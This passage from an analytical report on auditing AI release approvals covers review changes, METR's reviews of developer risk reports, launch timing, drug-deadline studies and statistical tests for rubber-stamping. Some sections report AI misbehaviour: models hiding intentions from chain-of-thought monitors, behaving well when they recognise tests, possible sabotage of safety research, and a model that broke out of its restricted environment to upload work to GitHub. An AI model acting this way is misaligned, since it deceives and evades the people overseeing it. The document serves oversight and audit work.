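| "The model refused 96% of requests." | "An earlier version of the model refused 96% of requests." | Wording |
| "The model refused 96% of requests." | "The release version refused 93% of requests." | Analysis |
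| "The filter will run on paid accounts." | "The filter will run on all accounts." | Safeguards |
| "We propose to release the model." | "We propose to release the model and test the safeguards in other languages within 30 days." | Release decision |

The spelling correction suggests only that somebody read that passage.

Adding "an earlier version of" is more troubling. The change makes the submission accurate, but if the developer's rules require a test of the release version, the approver found a disqualifying flaw and approved the release anyway.

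The new 93% figure is much better evidence, because the team had to run the test again and a bad result could have stopped the launch. The approver had the file open for only 90 minutes, so the auditor should check that the test system recorded a run in that time.

If the rules required a filter on every account, the fourth change fixed a disqualifying flaw before launch. The review would then have stopped the release, if only for an hour, and it would be wrong to say that none of the 24 reviews stopped a release. The auditor would still need to confirm that the filter was running on free accounts on Thursday morning.

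The last change is the same condition that the log already records, which was due after launch. It looks like the most important change because it alters the proposed decision, but an auditor who counted both the condition and the changed sentence would be counting one decision twice.

### Decisions copied from a draft

Sometimes the approver changes nothing, even in the written reasons for the decision. An article in the *Houston Law Review* (2018) reported that judges reviewing death sentences in Harris County, Texas, adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings word for word in nearly all cases. Findings are the judge's written account of the facts, and the prisoner's lawyers normally dispute the prosecutors' version.

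One copied document proves little, since the prosecutors may have been right and a judge who agrees with a well-written draft has no reason to rephrase it. Copying in nearly every case is harder to explain, because a judge who weighed each disputed finding would probably correct an overstatement now and then. Even so, it doesn't establish that the judges would have signed a draft with a serious error.

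Copied mistakes are better evidence of a rubber stamp than identical wording is. The Utah judge who approved a search warrant in 39 seconds, for example, also repeated the officer's mistake in filling in the form. Identical wording is weaker evidence in an AI release than in a disputed court case, because the team normally drafts the proposed decision and nobody submits a rival draft. An auditor could instead find statements in the draft that were already false or out of date on the day of the approval, and count how many the approver corrected. This works only if the team didn't deliberately leave errors in for the approver to find.

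### Outside reviews of AI risk reports

METR's reviews for OpenAI and Anthropic are among the few public cases in which one can follow an AI developer's response to particular objections.

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations made before the release of gpt-oss-120b, and it gave reasons for leaving out the rest. METR counted eight as implemented and another, the request for clear risk criteria, as partly addressed, which may explain the difference. In response to the recommendations on ProtocolQA, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of the test because an earlier version had overestimated their performance. It also retrained the model on biology protocols containing deliberate errors to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

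These changes were to the analysis. The review left little room for any other kind, because OpenAI limited the recommendations to testing and to work it could finish within 14 business days. The reviewers did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model's weights. They suggested one low-priority safeguard, which OpenAI did not adopt.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was very little risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic's report changed between 20 August 2025, when the reviewers received a draft, and 26 October 2025. The models were already in use, so the review could not affect their release.

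One of the reviewers' questions was how much pressure training had put on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

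An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of these 12 were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 were gone. On METR's scale, a significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't affect the main conclusion. Only a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion, and neither version listed one, so Anthropic's revisions improved the argument for a conclusion that was never in much doubt.

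In the published review, the reviewers still disagreed with Anthropic on several points. They thought that a model might learn to hide misaligned goals, or to recognise that it was in a test, without writing down any reasoning about it. They also said that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Anthropic approved the review for publication without changes.

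The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, is close to a public version of the comparison described above. The reviewers received the report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic their draft review on 25 February. They received a revised report on 3 March and then published separate reviews of the two versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, lists the objections that the revision removed: two significant issues, six minor ones and one that had already been settled privately.

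One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the source of dangerous goals. The reviewers pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages of training. They classified all nine objections as problems of reasoning or information. They also recommended a stronger safeguard, extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%, but this was still only a recommendation in March.

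The main objections also remained. The reviewers thought Opus 4.6 might behave well in tests because it recognised them, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. They agreed the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that someone approving a model before launch doesn't have.

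Much of Anthropic's evidence about those abilities came from a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic then contacted the five employees who had initially given answers other than "unlikely". The March review stated that all five had changed their answers, but Anthropic later told the reviewers that one had never directly answered the question. The original version of a second review, which METR (2026) summarised in May, therefore objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

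The reviewers expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore removed one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant and three minor issues. The most serious was probably that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the risk could be substantial even if every employee chose it. Fixing this would require a new survey, whereas the two expected corrections needed only a few words. Judging a developer by the number of objections it resolves tends to reward it for making the easiest repairs.

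The reviewers considered the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere, including months of public use. An auditor who asks only whether the reviewer and the developer reached the same verdict could miss this kind of disagreement.

Reviewers can also change their review in response to the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made minor changes to their review of the August 2026 report after Anthropic commented on the review. They kept their conclusions, although Anthropic had the right to veto publication. An auditor should keep successive versions of both the submission and the reviewers' comments, in case somebody persuades a reviewer to soften an objection.

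Another part of the August report led to a more substantial disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. The reviewers calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

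An outsider who compared only the public versions could misjudge what people inside the company knew. The reviewers could not fully close this gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

The lessons from these reviews apply only partly to release approvals. METR could criticise the developers' evidence but had no power to refuse a release, and most of its reviews concerned models that people were already using. Listing each objection and what became of it would work equally well before a launch.

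### When an unchanged submission is a good sign

If a team submits a model with no flaws and a clear account of the tests, a careful approver has no changes to request, so the submission looks the same as it would after a rubber stamp. The auditor then has to look for other evidence of review, such as questions that the team answered satisfactorily.

In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic had written that the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR's reviewers wanted to know why. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection even though the explanation didn't appear in the report. Comparing the two texts would not have revealed that exchange.

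Sometimes an approver points out a problem that the team already planned to fix. Say the team decides on Monday to extend a filter to free accounts. On Tuesday at 14:20 the approver, who hasn't seen the plan, points out that free accounts are unprotected, and by 15:00 the team has made the change. The comment is decent evidence that the approver would have noticed if the team had forgotten, even though it didn't cause the change. If the approver had read the plan first and merely repeated it, the comment would be almost no evidence of this. The auditor therefore needs to know when the team made its plan and when the approver first saw it.

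The last case is a reviewer whose objection the approver rejects. Suppose an adviser wants filter tests in Portuguese before launch. The approver could reply in either of these ways:

- "We have considered this carefully and are comfortable with the risk."
- "The rules require tests in every language we offer at launch. This launch is in English only, and the filter blocks requests in other languages. If we add Portuguese, the tests have to come first."

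Both replies leave the submission unchanged. The first would fit any objection to any model. The second answers the specific objection, and a colleague can check the rule and the filter. It also states what would change the decision, which is some evidence that the approver would have stopped the launch if the facts had been different.

An approver's reason for refusing a change can be well written and still be an excuse. If the filter doesn't block Portuguese, the approver has overruled a valid objection for a false reason, so an auditor should check the facts before giving credit for the explanation. It also helps to read the approver's replies to other objections. If the approver always finds an excellent reason to go ahead, advisers have no more influence over the launch than if the approver never replied.

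## Approval timing relative to launch

An approver can insist on a repair more easily if there is still time to make it. The indicator is slack, the time between the approval and the planned launch. In Review 17, the approver signed on Tuesday at 15:30 and the team planned to launch on Thursday at 09:00, which left 41.5 hours of slack. If the team works from 09:00 to 17:00, only 9.5 of those were working hours.

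Whether that is enough depends on what the team would have to do after a refusal:

*launch delay = repair time + retesting time + time for a second review − slack*

If the result is zero or less, the team can fix the flaw and still launch on schedule. Here are five flaws that the approver in Review 17 might have found. The times, in hours, are invented and assume that people would work overnight in an emergency.

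| Flaw | Repair | Retesting | Second review | Launch delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter is switched off for free accounts | 2 | 4 | 1 | None |
| The password-theft test used an earlier version of the model | 0 | 16 | 2 | None |
| The filter misses a well-known attack | 60 | 24 | 4 | 46.5 |
| Nobody has tested the filter in languages other than English | 0 | 120 | 4 | 82.5 |
| The model hides failed steps from users and needs retraining | 336 | 168 | 8 | 470.5 |

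The approver could have insisted on fixing either of the first two flaws without delaying the launch, unless the repeated test went badly. Fixing the third would have delayed the launch to Saturday morning, which in practice probably means Monday.

The approver handled the fourth flaw by requiring tests that were due after launch. Running them first would have delayed the launch by about three and a half days. If most of a developer's post-launch conditions come from reviews with little slack, approvers may be deciding what to ask for based on the launch date.

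A review that ends shortly before the planned launch can still be substantive, because launch dates can move. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra when its planned launch was days or weeks away.

An approver who signs three weeks before launch leaves time for most repairs but may be relying on incomplete evidence, and the team may change the model afterwards. One solution is for the approver to sign early, then confirm a day or two before launch what has changed and which results have come in. The approval date shows how much time there was for large repairs, and the confirmation date shows whether anyone checked the final version.

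### The order of events

The calculation assumes that testing ended before approval and that approval came before launch, but the timestamps may show a different order.

A test result can't have influenced an approval signed before the test finished. Outside testers had access to versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the model launched on 13 May. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published testing periods that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. OpenAI may not have needed the later tests for its decision. An auditor should check whether the approval lists any unfinished tests and the results that would reverse it. Without those details, a bad result could arrive after the launch with nobody responsible for acting on it.

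A launch announcement that comes before the approval is harder to interpret. Companies have to reserve computing capacity and brief customers, so they often choose a date well in advance. But a public date makes a refusal embarrassing as well as expensive. An auditor could find out when the company first told customers or journalists the date, and whether it made clear that the release still depended on a review.

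An approval dated after the release can't have stopped it, but the late date may have a harmless explanation. The approver may have agreed in a meeting and filled in the form later, or the approval may cover a second stage with more customers. An urgent repair to a model already in use may also have to go out before anyone completes the paperwork. The auditor should look for evidence from the time, such as a message sent before the launch. A backdated signature would hide the fact that the approval came late.

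Tests can also finish on time but cover an earlier version of the model than the one released. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 but tested an earlier version, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this is unavoidable, since a developer that repeated every test after every small change would never finish. The auditor needs a list of what changed after the tested version and which tests the developer repeated. The old results on cyberattacks probably still hold if the team only adjusted the model's tone, but if it retrained the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, somebody should measure again how often it refuses harmful ones.

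### Drug approvals before deadlines

The largest studies of approval timing concern drugs. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers more than 8,000 approvals from the United States, the European Union, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. If regulators approved drugs at a steady rate, each month would have about 8.3% of approvals. December had 18.6% overall, with 15.1% in the United States and 21.1% elsewhere.

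Approvals also rose in roughly the last ten days of each month, which had 45.5% more approvals than other parts of the month in the United States and 50.5% more elsewhere. They increased in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, and in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had this effect in the other countries.

The researchers then compared reports of adverse effects, which were available only for the US and the EU. They controlled for the disease and the year of approval. Converted into percentages, their estimates of the additional reports are:

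| When the regulator approved the drug | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% | 18% |
| Last ten days or so of a month | 24% | 8% |

The US estimate for December and the EU estimate for month-ends are fairly uncertain. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reports in the US, but not in the EU.

Cohen and colleagues argue that regulators hurry to clear their desks before a natural break and review the last few drugs less carefully. They tested three other explanations:

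- **The drugs were more popular.** A widely used drug attracts more reports even if it is safe. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for market size in the US.
- **Regulators left the hardest drugs until last.** Drugs approved in December or at month-ends were no more novel in their chemistry or their biological target, and December approvals had not spent unusually long under review.
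- **Companies timed their applications to get a lenient review.** The researchers calculated when each American decision was due. Drugs due in December had no more reports than others, and perhaps slightly fewer.

Formal deadlines don't explain the surges either. The target for an ordinary review is 300 days in the US, 210 in the EU and 360 in Japan, so the deadlines give no reason for decisions to fall due in December in all three. The American regulator, the FDA, also counts its output by a fiscal year that ends in September.

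Workload provides further support. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each American drug approved that month had about 10% more reports, and the European figure was similar. There is no obvious reason the drugs themselves would be riskier in only those years.

This is good evidence that reviews were hasty, but the researchers could not observe how carefully anyone read an application. They also had no dates for rejections and could not measure how much patients gained from the additional drugs. If regulators are normally too strict, some of the hurried approvals may have done more good than harm.

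Their explanation for why haste leads to approval rather than refusal is relevant to AI. Everyone can count approvals, and companies and patients protest against refusals, but the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Similarly, an AI developer's staff can see a launch, but nobody sees the harm that a refusal prevented.

An earlier dispute concerned the FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs. The agency had promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, March 2008) reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning,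 the type used for serious risks.

The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had errors too. The percentage-point gap between the groups barely changed, but the risk for drugs approved near deadlines fell from nearly five times that of the others to three times. The percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings made a considerable difference.

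*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions cluster before deadlines. Cohen and colleagues read both of Carpenter's studies as linking approvals made before deadlines to later safety problems, but they also cite two papers, from 2008 and 2017, that question how robust the original result was. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had replied to Carpenter in 2008, was an author of both papers.

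The main objection to Carpenter's comparison is that hard cases take longest. A drug with worrying trial results may use up all the available time and be approved just before the deadline, even if the review was excellent. Suppose that hard drugs had a 20% chance of a later safety problem and easy ones 3%. Haste would then not be needed to explain the corrected figures if hard drugs made up 71% of the approvals near a deadline and 12% of the others. That difference is large but possible. The December study is less vulnerable to this objection because December falls at a different stage of each drug's review.

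An approver may sign an AI release on the last evening because a difficult problem took until then to resolve. In that case, the record should contain questions and repeated tests from the preceding days. Review 17 has neither, because the approver first opened the submission 90 minutes before signing.

The percentages for drugs don't apply to release approvals, and a developer with 24 reviews would have far too few to detect a 20% difference in later problems. The developer could still check whether approvals cluster before conferences, holidays or the end of a quarter.

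Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators re-examine drugs approved just before such dates, and do so before the drugs go on sale. A developer could do something similar with approvals signed in the last two days before a launch, by releasing to a small group of customers first and having someone other than the original approver reread the submission before the wider release.

### Testing time before AI releases

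Developers rarely publish the date of an approval, so outsiders can't calculate the slack. They know more about how long outside organisations had to test the models. These examples come from the list by miclchen:

| Model | Launch | Tester | Published testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
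| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
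| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most types of severe risk and most testing methods. Of the listed models, only GPT-5 might have met that standard. METR received a first version four weeks before launch, but it isn't clear whether its access lasted until then. The list leaves out models whose developers published no testing times, so it may not be typical.

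METR's tests of o1-preview ended on 9 September 2024, three days before the launch, so OpenAI's approver signed at most three days before launch or signed without the complete results. For GPT-5, METR shared preliminary results six days before the launch, which might be enough time to repair a filter but probably not to retrain a model.

Anthropic acknowledged that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received "fairly short notice". Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ten days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. An approver should not treat the lack of an assessment as a test that the model passed.

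Developers can reasonably argue that a short final test matters less if they have tested throughout development. They also have access to the model for longer than any outsider. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. An auditor should count earlier tests if the record shows their dates and the model version tested. Ordinary use by employees is weaker evidence, because they may not be looking for flaws.

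Early testing also addresses risks that arise before launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use of a model can cause unacceptable harm, and that someone could steal a model that the company has only stored. Even a careful approval just before public launch comes too late to prevent harm or theft that happens earlier.

Some flaws also take a long time to appear. In the July 2026 case that led OpenAI to suspend its staff's access to a model, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restricted environment. It found one and uploaded its work to GitHub, which the restrictions should have prevented. OpenAI reported that earlier models had given up. A 30-minute test would have missed the breach. Models of this kind can work for days or weeks, and a test of a week-long task takes at least a week even if the developer runs hundreds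 of copies at once.

By the end of November, Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Neither delay would appear as slack in a release log, because a paused release may have no planned launch date and the training delay came before there was a model to approve.

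### A minimum testing period before internal use

If launch dates squeeze testing, one remedy is a mandatory minimum testing period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes that a developer first file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of calendar days, the developer could then use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to find.

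The rule would apply once a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer could continue training during the wait, and annawang argues that blocking training too would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission.

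In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a related rule, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The proposal is narrower than annawang's rule because it covers research on new capabilities rather than all internal use. It also has a different main purpose, which is to stop AI systems from improving their successors too quickly for people to keep control.

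Most of the criticism so far concerns that purpose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, while Anthropic's shorter wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

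elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, thought that limiting the share of computing power for capabilities research would work about as well, or slightly better. But a limit on computing power wouldn't guarantee testers any particular number of days.

The rule has clearer advantages as a way to improve approvals. Everyone would know the earliest possible date in advance, so a team would gain nothing by pressing for a signature before then. The hash would also show whether the tested version is the one the company uses.

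But a repair that changes the weights produces a new hash, so under a literal reading of annawang's rule, the wait would start again. That would give the testers time to check the repair, but it could also tempt a team to add a quick filter when the model needs retraining.

A waiting period also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the model during it. A developer could leave the model untouched for 14 days and then approve it in an hour, so an auditor would still need each test's start and end dates. Even diligent testing could take 12 of the 14 days, leaving two days for the approver to read the results and the team to fix any flaws. That is only six and a half hours more than the slack in Review 17.

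## What a long run of approvals shows: base rates and small samples

None of the 24 reviews in the invented log stopped a release. The approver may never stop anything, or may be careful and have happened to receive 24 sound submissions. Which explanation is more likely depends on the base rate of disqualifying flaws, which is the share of submissions that arrive with one.

Suppose a substantive review catches 80% of disqualifying flaws and never stops a sound submission. If 5% of submissions have such a flaw, the review stops 4% of them (0.05 × 0.8) and approves the other 96%. The probability that it approves 24 in a row is

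*0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.375*

or about 38%. A rubber stamp that approves everything would produce the same log with certainty, so the log is about 2.7 times as likely under a rubber stamp (1 ÷ 0.375). That is weak evidence. If 20% of submissions have a flaw, the probability falls to 0.84²⁴, or about 1.5%, and the log is 66 times as likely under a rubber stamp.

The last column of the table shows what an auditor should conclude from the log if they initially thought there was a 10% chance of a rubber stamp.

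| Share of submissions with a flaw | Chance that a substantive review stops none of 24 | How many times as likely the log is under a rubber stamp | Probability of a rubber stamp after seeing the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5% | 38% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10% | 14% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 66 | 88% |

An auditor therefore needs an estimate of the flaw rate to tell whether the same 24 approvals are strong evidence of rubber-stamping or almost no evidence of it.

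Careful reviewers also sometimes stop sound releases. If they stop 10% of them, they would approve 24 releases in a row only 3% of the time, even with a flaw rate of 5%. A run of 24 approvals is also weak evidence that a reviewer is a rubber stamp rather than lax. With a flaw rate of 20%, a reviewer who catches 15% of flaws would still have a 48% chance of approving all 24.

The calculation also treats the submissions as independent. If the 24 were six models with four versions each, and all versions of a model shared the same flaws and got the same verdict, the log would contain only six separate tests. At a flaw rate of 20%, the log would then be 2.8 times as likely under a rubber stamp as under a substantive review, not 66 times.

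### Where a flaw rate could come from

The estimate has to describe submissions as reviewers receive them, after teams have fixed whatever they expected reviewers to object to. It could be based on incidents after launch, but not every incident means the submission was flawed.

Breast cancer screening has the same difficulty. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues re-examined the images of 158 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds (*The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, 1989). The screening had missed 26% of them through technical or human error. Another 58% had shown no suspicious signs at the previous screening, and 16% were invisible on the X-ray even at diagnosis. Similarly, a released model may fail against an attack that nobody knew about at the time of approval. Counting incidents can also underestimate the flaw rate, because some flaws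 never cause harm that anyone notices.

Another source of evidence is a second reading of some approved submissions by independent experts. They should not know what happened after launch, since problems are easier to see in hindsight. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* reports that in some studies up to half of cancers had visible signs on earlier images, but these ranged from harmless-looking details to obvious signs that had been missed. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) gives estimates of 10% to 35% for the share that radiologists missed, depending partly on whether the second reader knows about the later cancer.

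Suppose the experts reread 12 of the 24 submissions and find one disqualifying flaw. The best estimate of the flaw rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%, which includes every flaw rate in the table.

A flaw found in an approved submission is more useful evidence than an estimate of the flaw rate. The approver stopped nothing, so they missed or let through any flaw that was visible in a submission. A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws would miss a single flaw 20% of the time and three out of three only 0.8% of the time. A rubber stamp passes every flaw, so it is five times as likely as that reviewer to let one through and 125 times as likely to let all three through, whatever the flaw rate. Planting known flaws gives the same kind of evidence without waiting for real ones.

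### An upper limit on the stop rate

Drug researchers use the rule of three to interpret a count of zero, such as when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. If an event never occurs in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/*n*. For the log, the limit is about 3/24, or 12.5%.

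The rule is an approximation for samples of more than about 30. The exact one-sided limit, which Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies to checking AI-written work, is

*1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%*

If the review stopped 11.7% of submissions in the long run, the chance of seeing 24 approvals in a row would be 5%. A higher stop rate would make that streak even less likely.

This limits the stop rate, the share of all submissions that the review stops. It limits the catch rate only if the auditor also knows how common flaws are. If 5% of submissions are flawed, even a perfect reviewer would stop only 5%, well below the limit of 11.7%, so the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If 20% are flawed, a stop rate of at most 11.7% means a catch rate of at most 59%.

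*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied, when a drug trial has none recorded. Lijo's calculation assumes a thorough search. Someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that an AI system makes errors in less than about 0.85% of its drafts. An approver's 24 signatures don't count as 24 such checks, because the question is whether the approver checked anything.

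The log would have to be much longer to help. At a flaw rate of 5%, it would need 74 approvals in a row before a rubber stamp was 20 times as likely to produce it as a review that catches 80% of flaws.

### False flags on single reviews

Base rates also matter when an auditor looks for individual rubber stamps. Suppose that 10% of reviews are rubber stamps and that an indicator, such as a very high implied reading speed, flags 80% of them. It also flags 10% of the other reviews, perhaps because those approvers had already read a draft. Among 1,000 reviews, the numbers would be:

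| | Rubber stamps | Other reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged reviews (47%) are rubber stamps, so an auditor who accused every flagged approver would be wrong more often than right. In a log of 24 reviews, the auditor could expect about four flags, two of them false.

The flag is still useful, because a flagged review has a 47% chance of being a rubber stamp, compared with 10% for all reviews and 2.4% for unflagged ones. A sensible response is to reread the flagged submissions and ask the approvers what else they had seen. If rubber stamps made up 2% of all reviews instead of 10%, only 14% of the reviews flagged by the same indicator would be rubber stamps. If they made up 30%, the figure would be 77%.

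### Combining indicators

The flag in this example is eight times as common among rubber stamps as among other reviews (80% compared with 10%). An auditor who sees it can therefore multiply the odds of a rubber stamp by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9, which is again 47%. A second flag with the same ratio would raise the odds to 64:9, or 88%.

That second step is valid only if the indicators are independent within each group. Among rubber stamps, reviews with the first flag must be no more likely than the rest to have the second, and the same must hold among the other reviews. This will often be false, because a late submission may lead to a short reading time, few questions and little slack.

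Suppose that, among reviews with the first flag, 90% of the rubber stamps and 60% of the others also have the second. The second flag then multiplies the odds of a rubber stamp by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 47% to 57%, not to 88%.

The two invented reviews below have opposite profiles. Each ratio is the trace's frequency among rubber stamps divided by its frequency among substantive reviews, so a ratio below 1 is evidence of a substantive review.

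| Indicator | Review A | Ratio | Review B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Enough for 20% of the submission | 3 | Enough for all of it | 1/2 |
| Slack | 12 hours | 2 | Three weeks | 1/2 |
| Questions | One, specific enough to pass all four tests | 1/10 | Fourteen, all vague | 2 |
| Changes | The team repeated a test and corrected the result | 1/5 | None | 2 |

Both reviews have two good signs and two bad ones, so they would score the same on a scorecard with one point per indicator. But the good signs in Review A are much stronger, because a rubber-stamp review rarely includes a specific question.

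A simple, cautious way to combine the four ratios is to pair those that may overlap as evidence and use only the stronger ratio from each pair. In Review A, the team repeated the test because of the question, so these two traces are largely the same evidence. Reading time and slack may both depend on how late the submission arrived. For Review A, this method gives 3 × 1/10 = 0.3, which lowers the probability of a rubber stamp from 10% to 3%. Multiplying all four ratios would lower it to 1%, which is overconfident. For Review B, 1/2 × 2 = 1, so the probability stays at 10% despite the impressive log.

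Review A's approver may still have missed a flaw in the four fifths of the submission they had no time to read.

Nobody knows the ratios precisely. To measure them, a developer would need many reviews whose quality it had established in some other way. Until then, an auditor can try a range of plausible ratios and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Ability and strictness

One reviewer may stop more releases than another because they are better at recognising flaws or because they are stricter. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to describe how people monitor AI systems.

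The theory assumes that each submission seems more or less worrying to the reviewer. Flawed submissions seem more worrying on average, but some sound ones look bad and some flawed ones look fine. The reviewer stops every submission that seems worrying enough to cross a threshold. The reviewer's ability, *d′*, is how far apart flawed and sound submissions look to them. The threshold's position is *c*. A reviewer with a higher *c* is more lenient and needs more evidence of a problem before stopping a release.

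*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Ability (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) |
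|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Equally able, stricter | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Equally able, more lenient | 49% | 2% | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Less able | 75% | 37% | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Refuses a quarter at random | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.67 |

The first three reviewers see flaws equally well, but the lenient one lets through about twice as many as the typical one. The less able reviewer catches as many flaws as the typical one but stops nearly four times as many sound releases. Asking this reviewer to be stricter would stop even more sound releases, so training or a clearer submission would be a better remedy.

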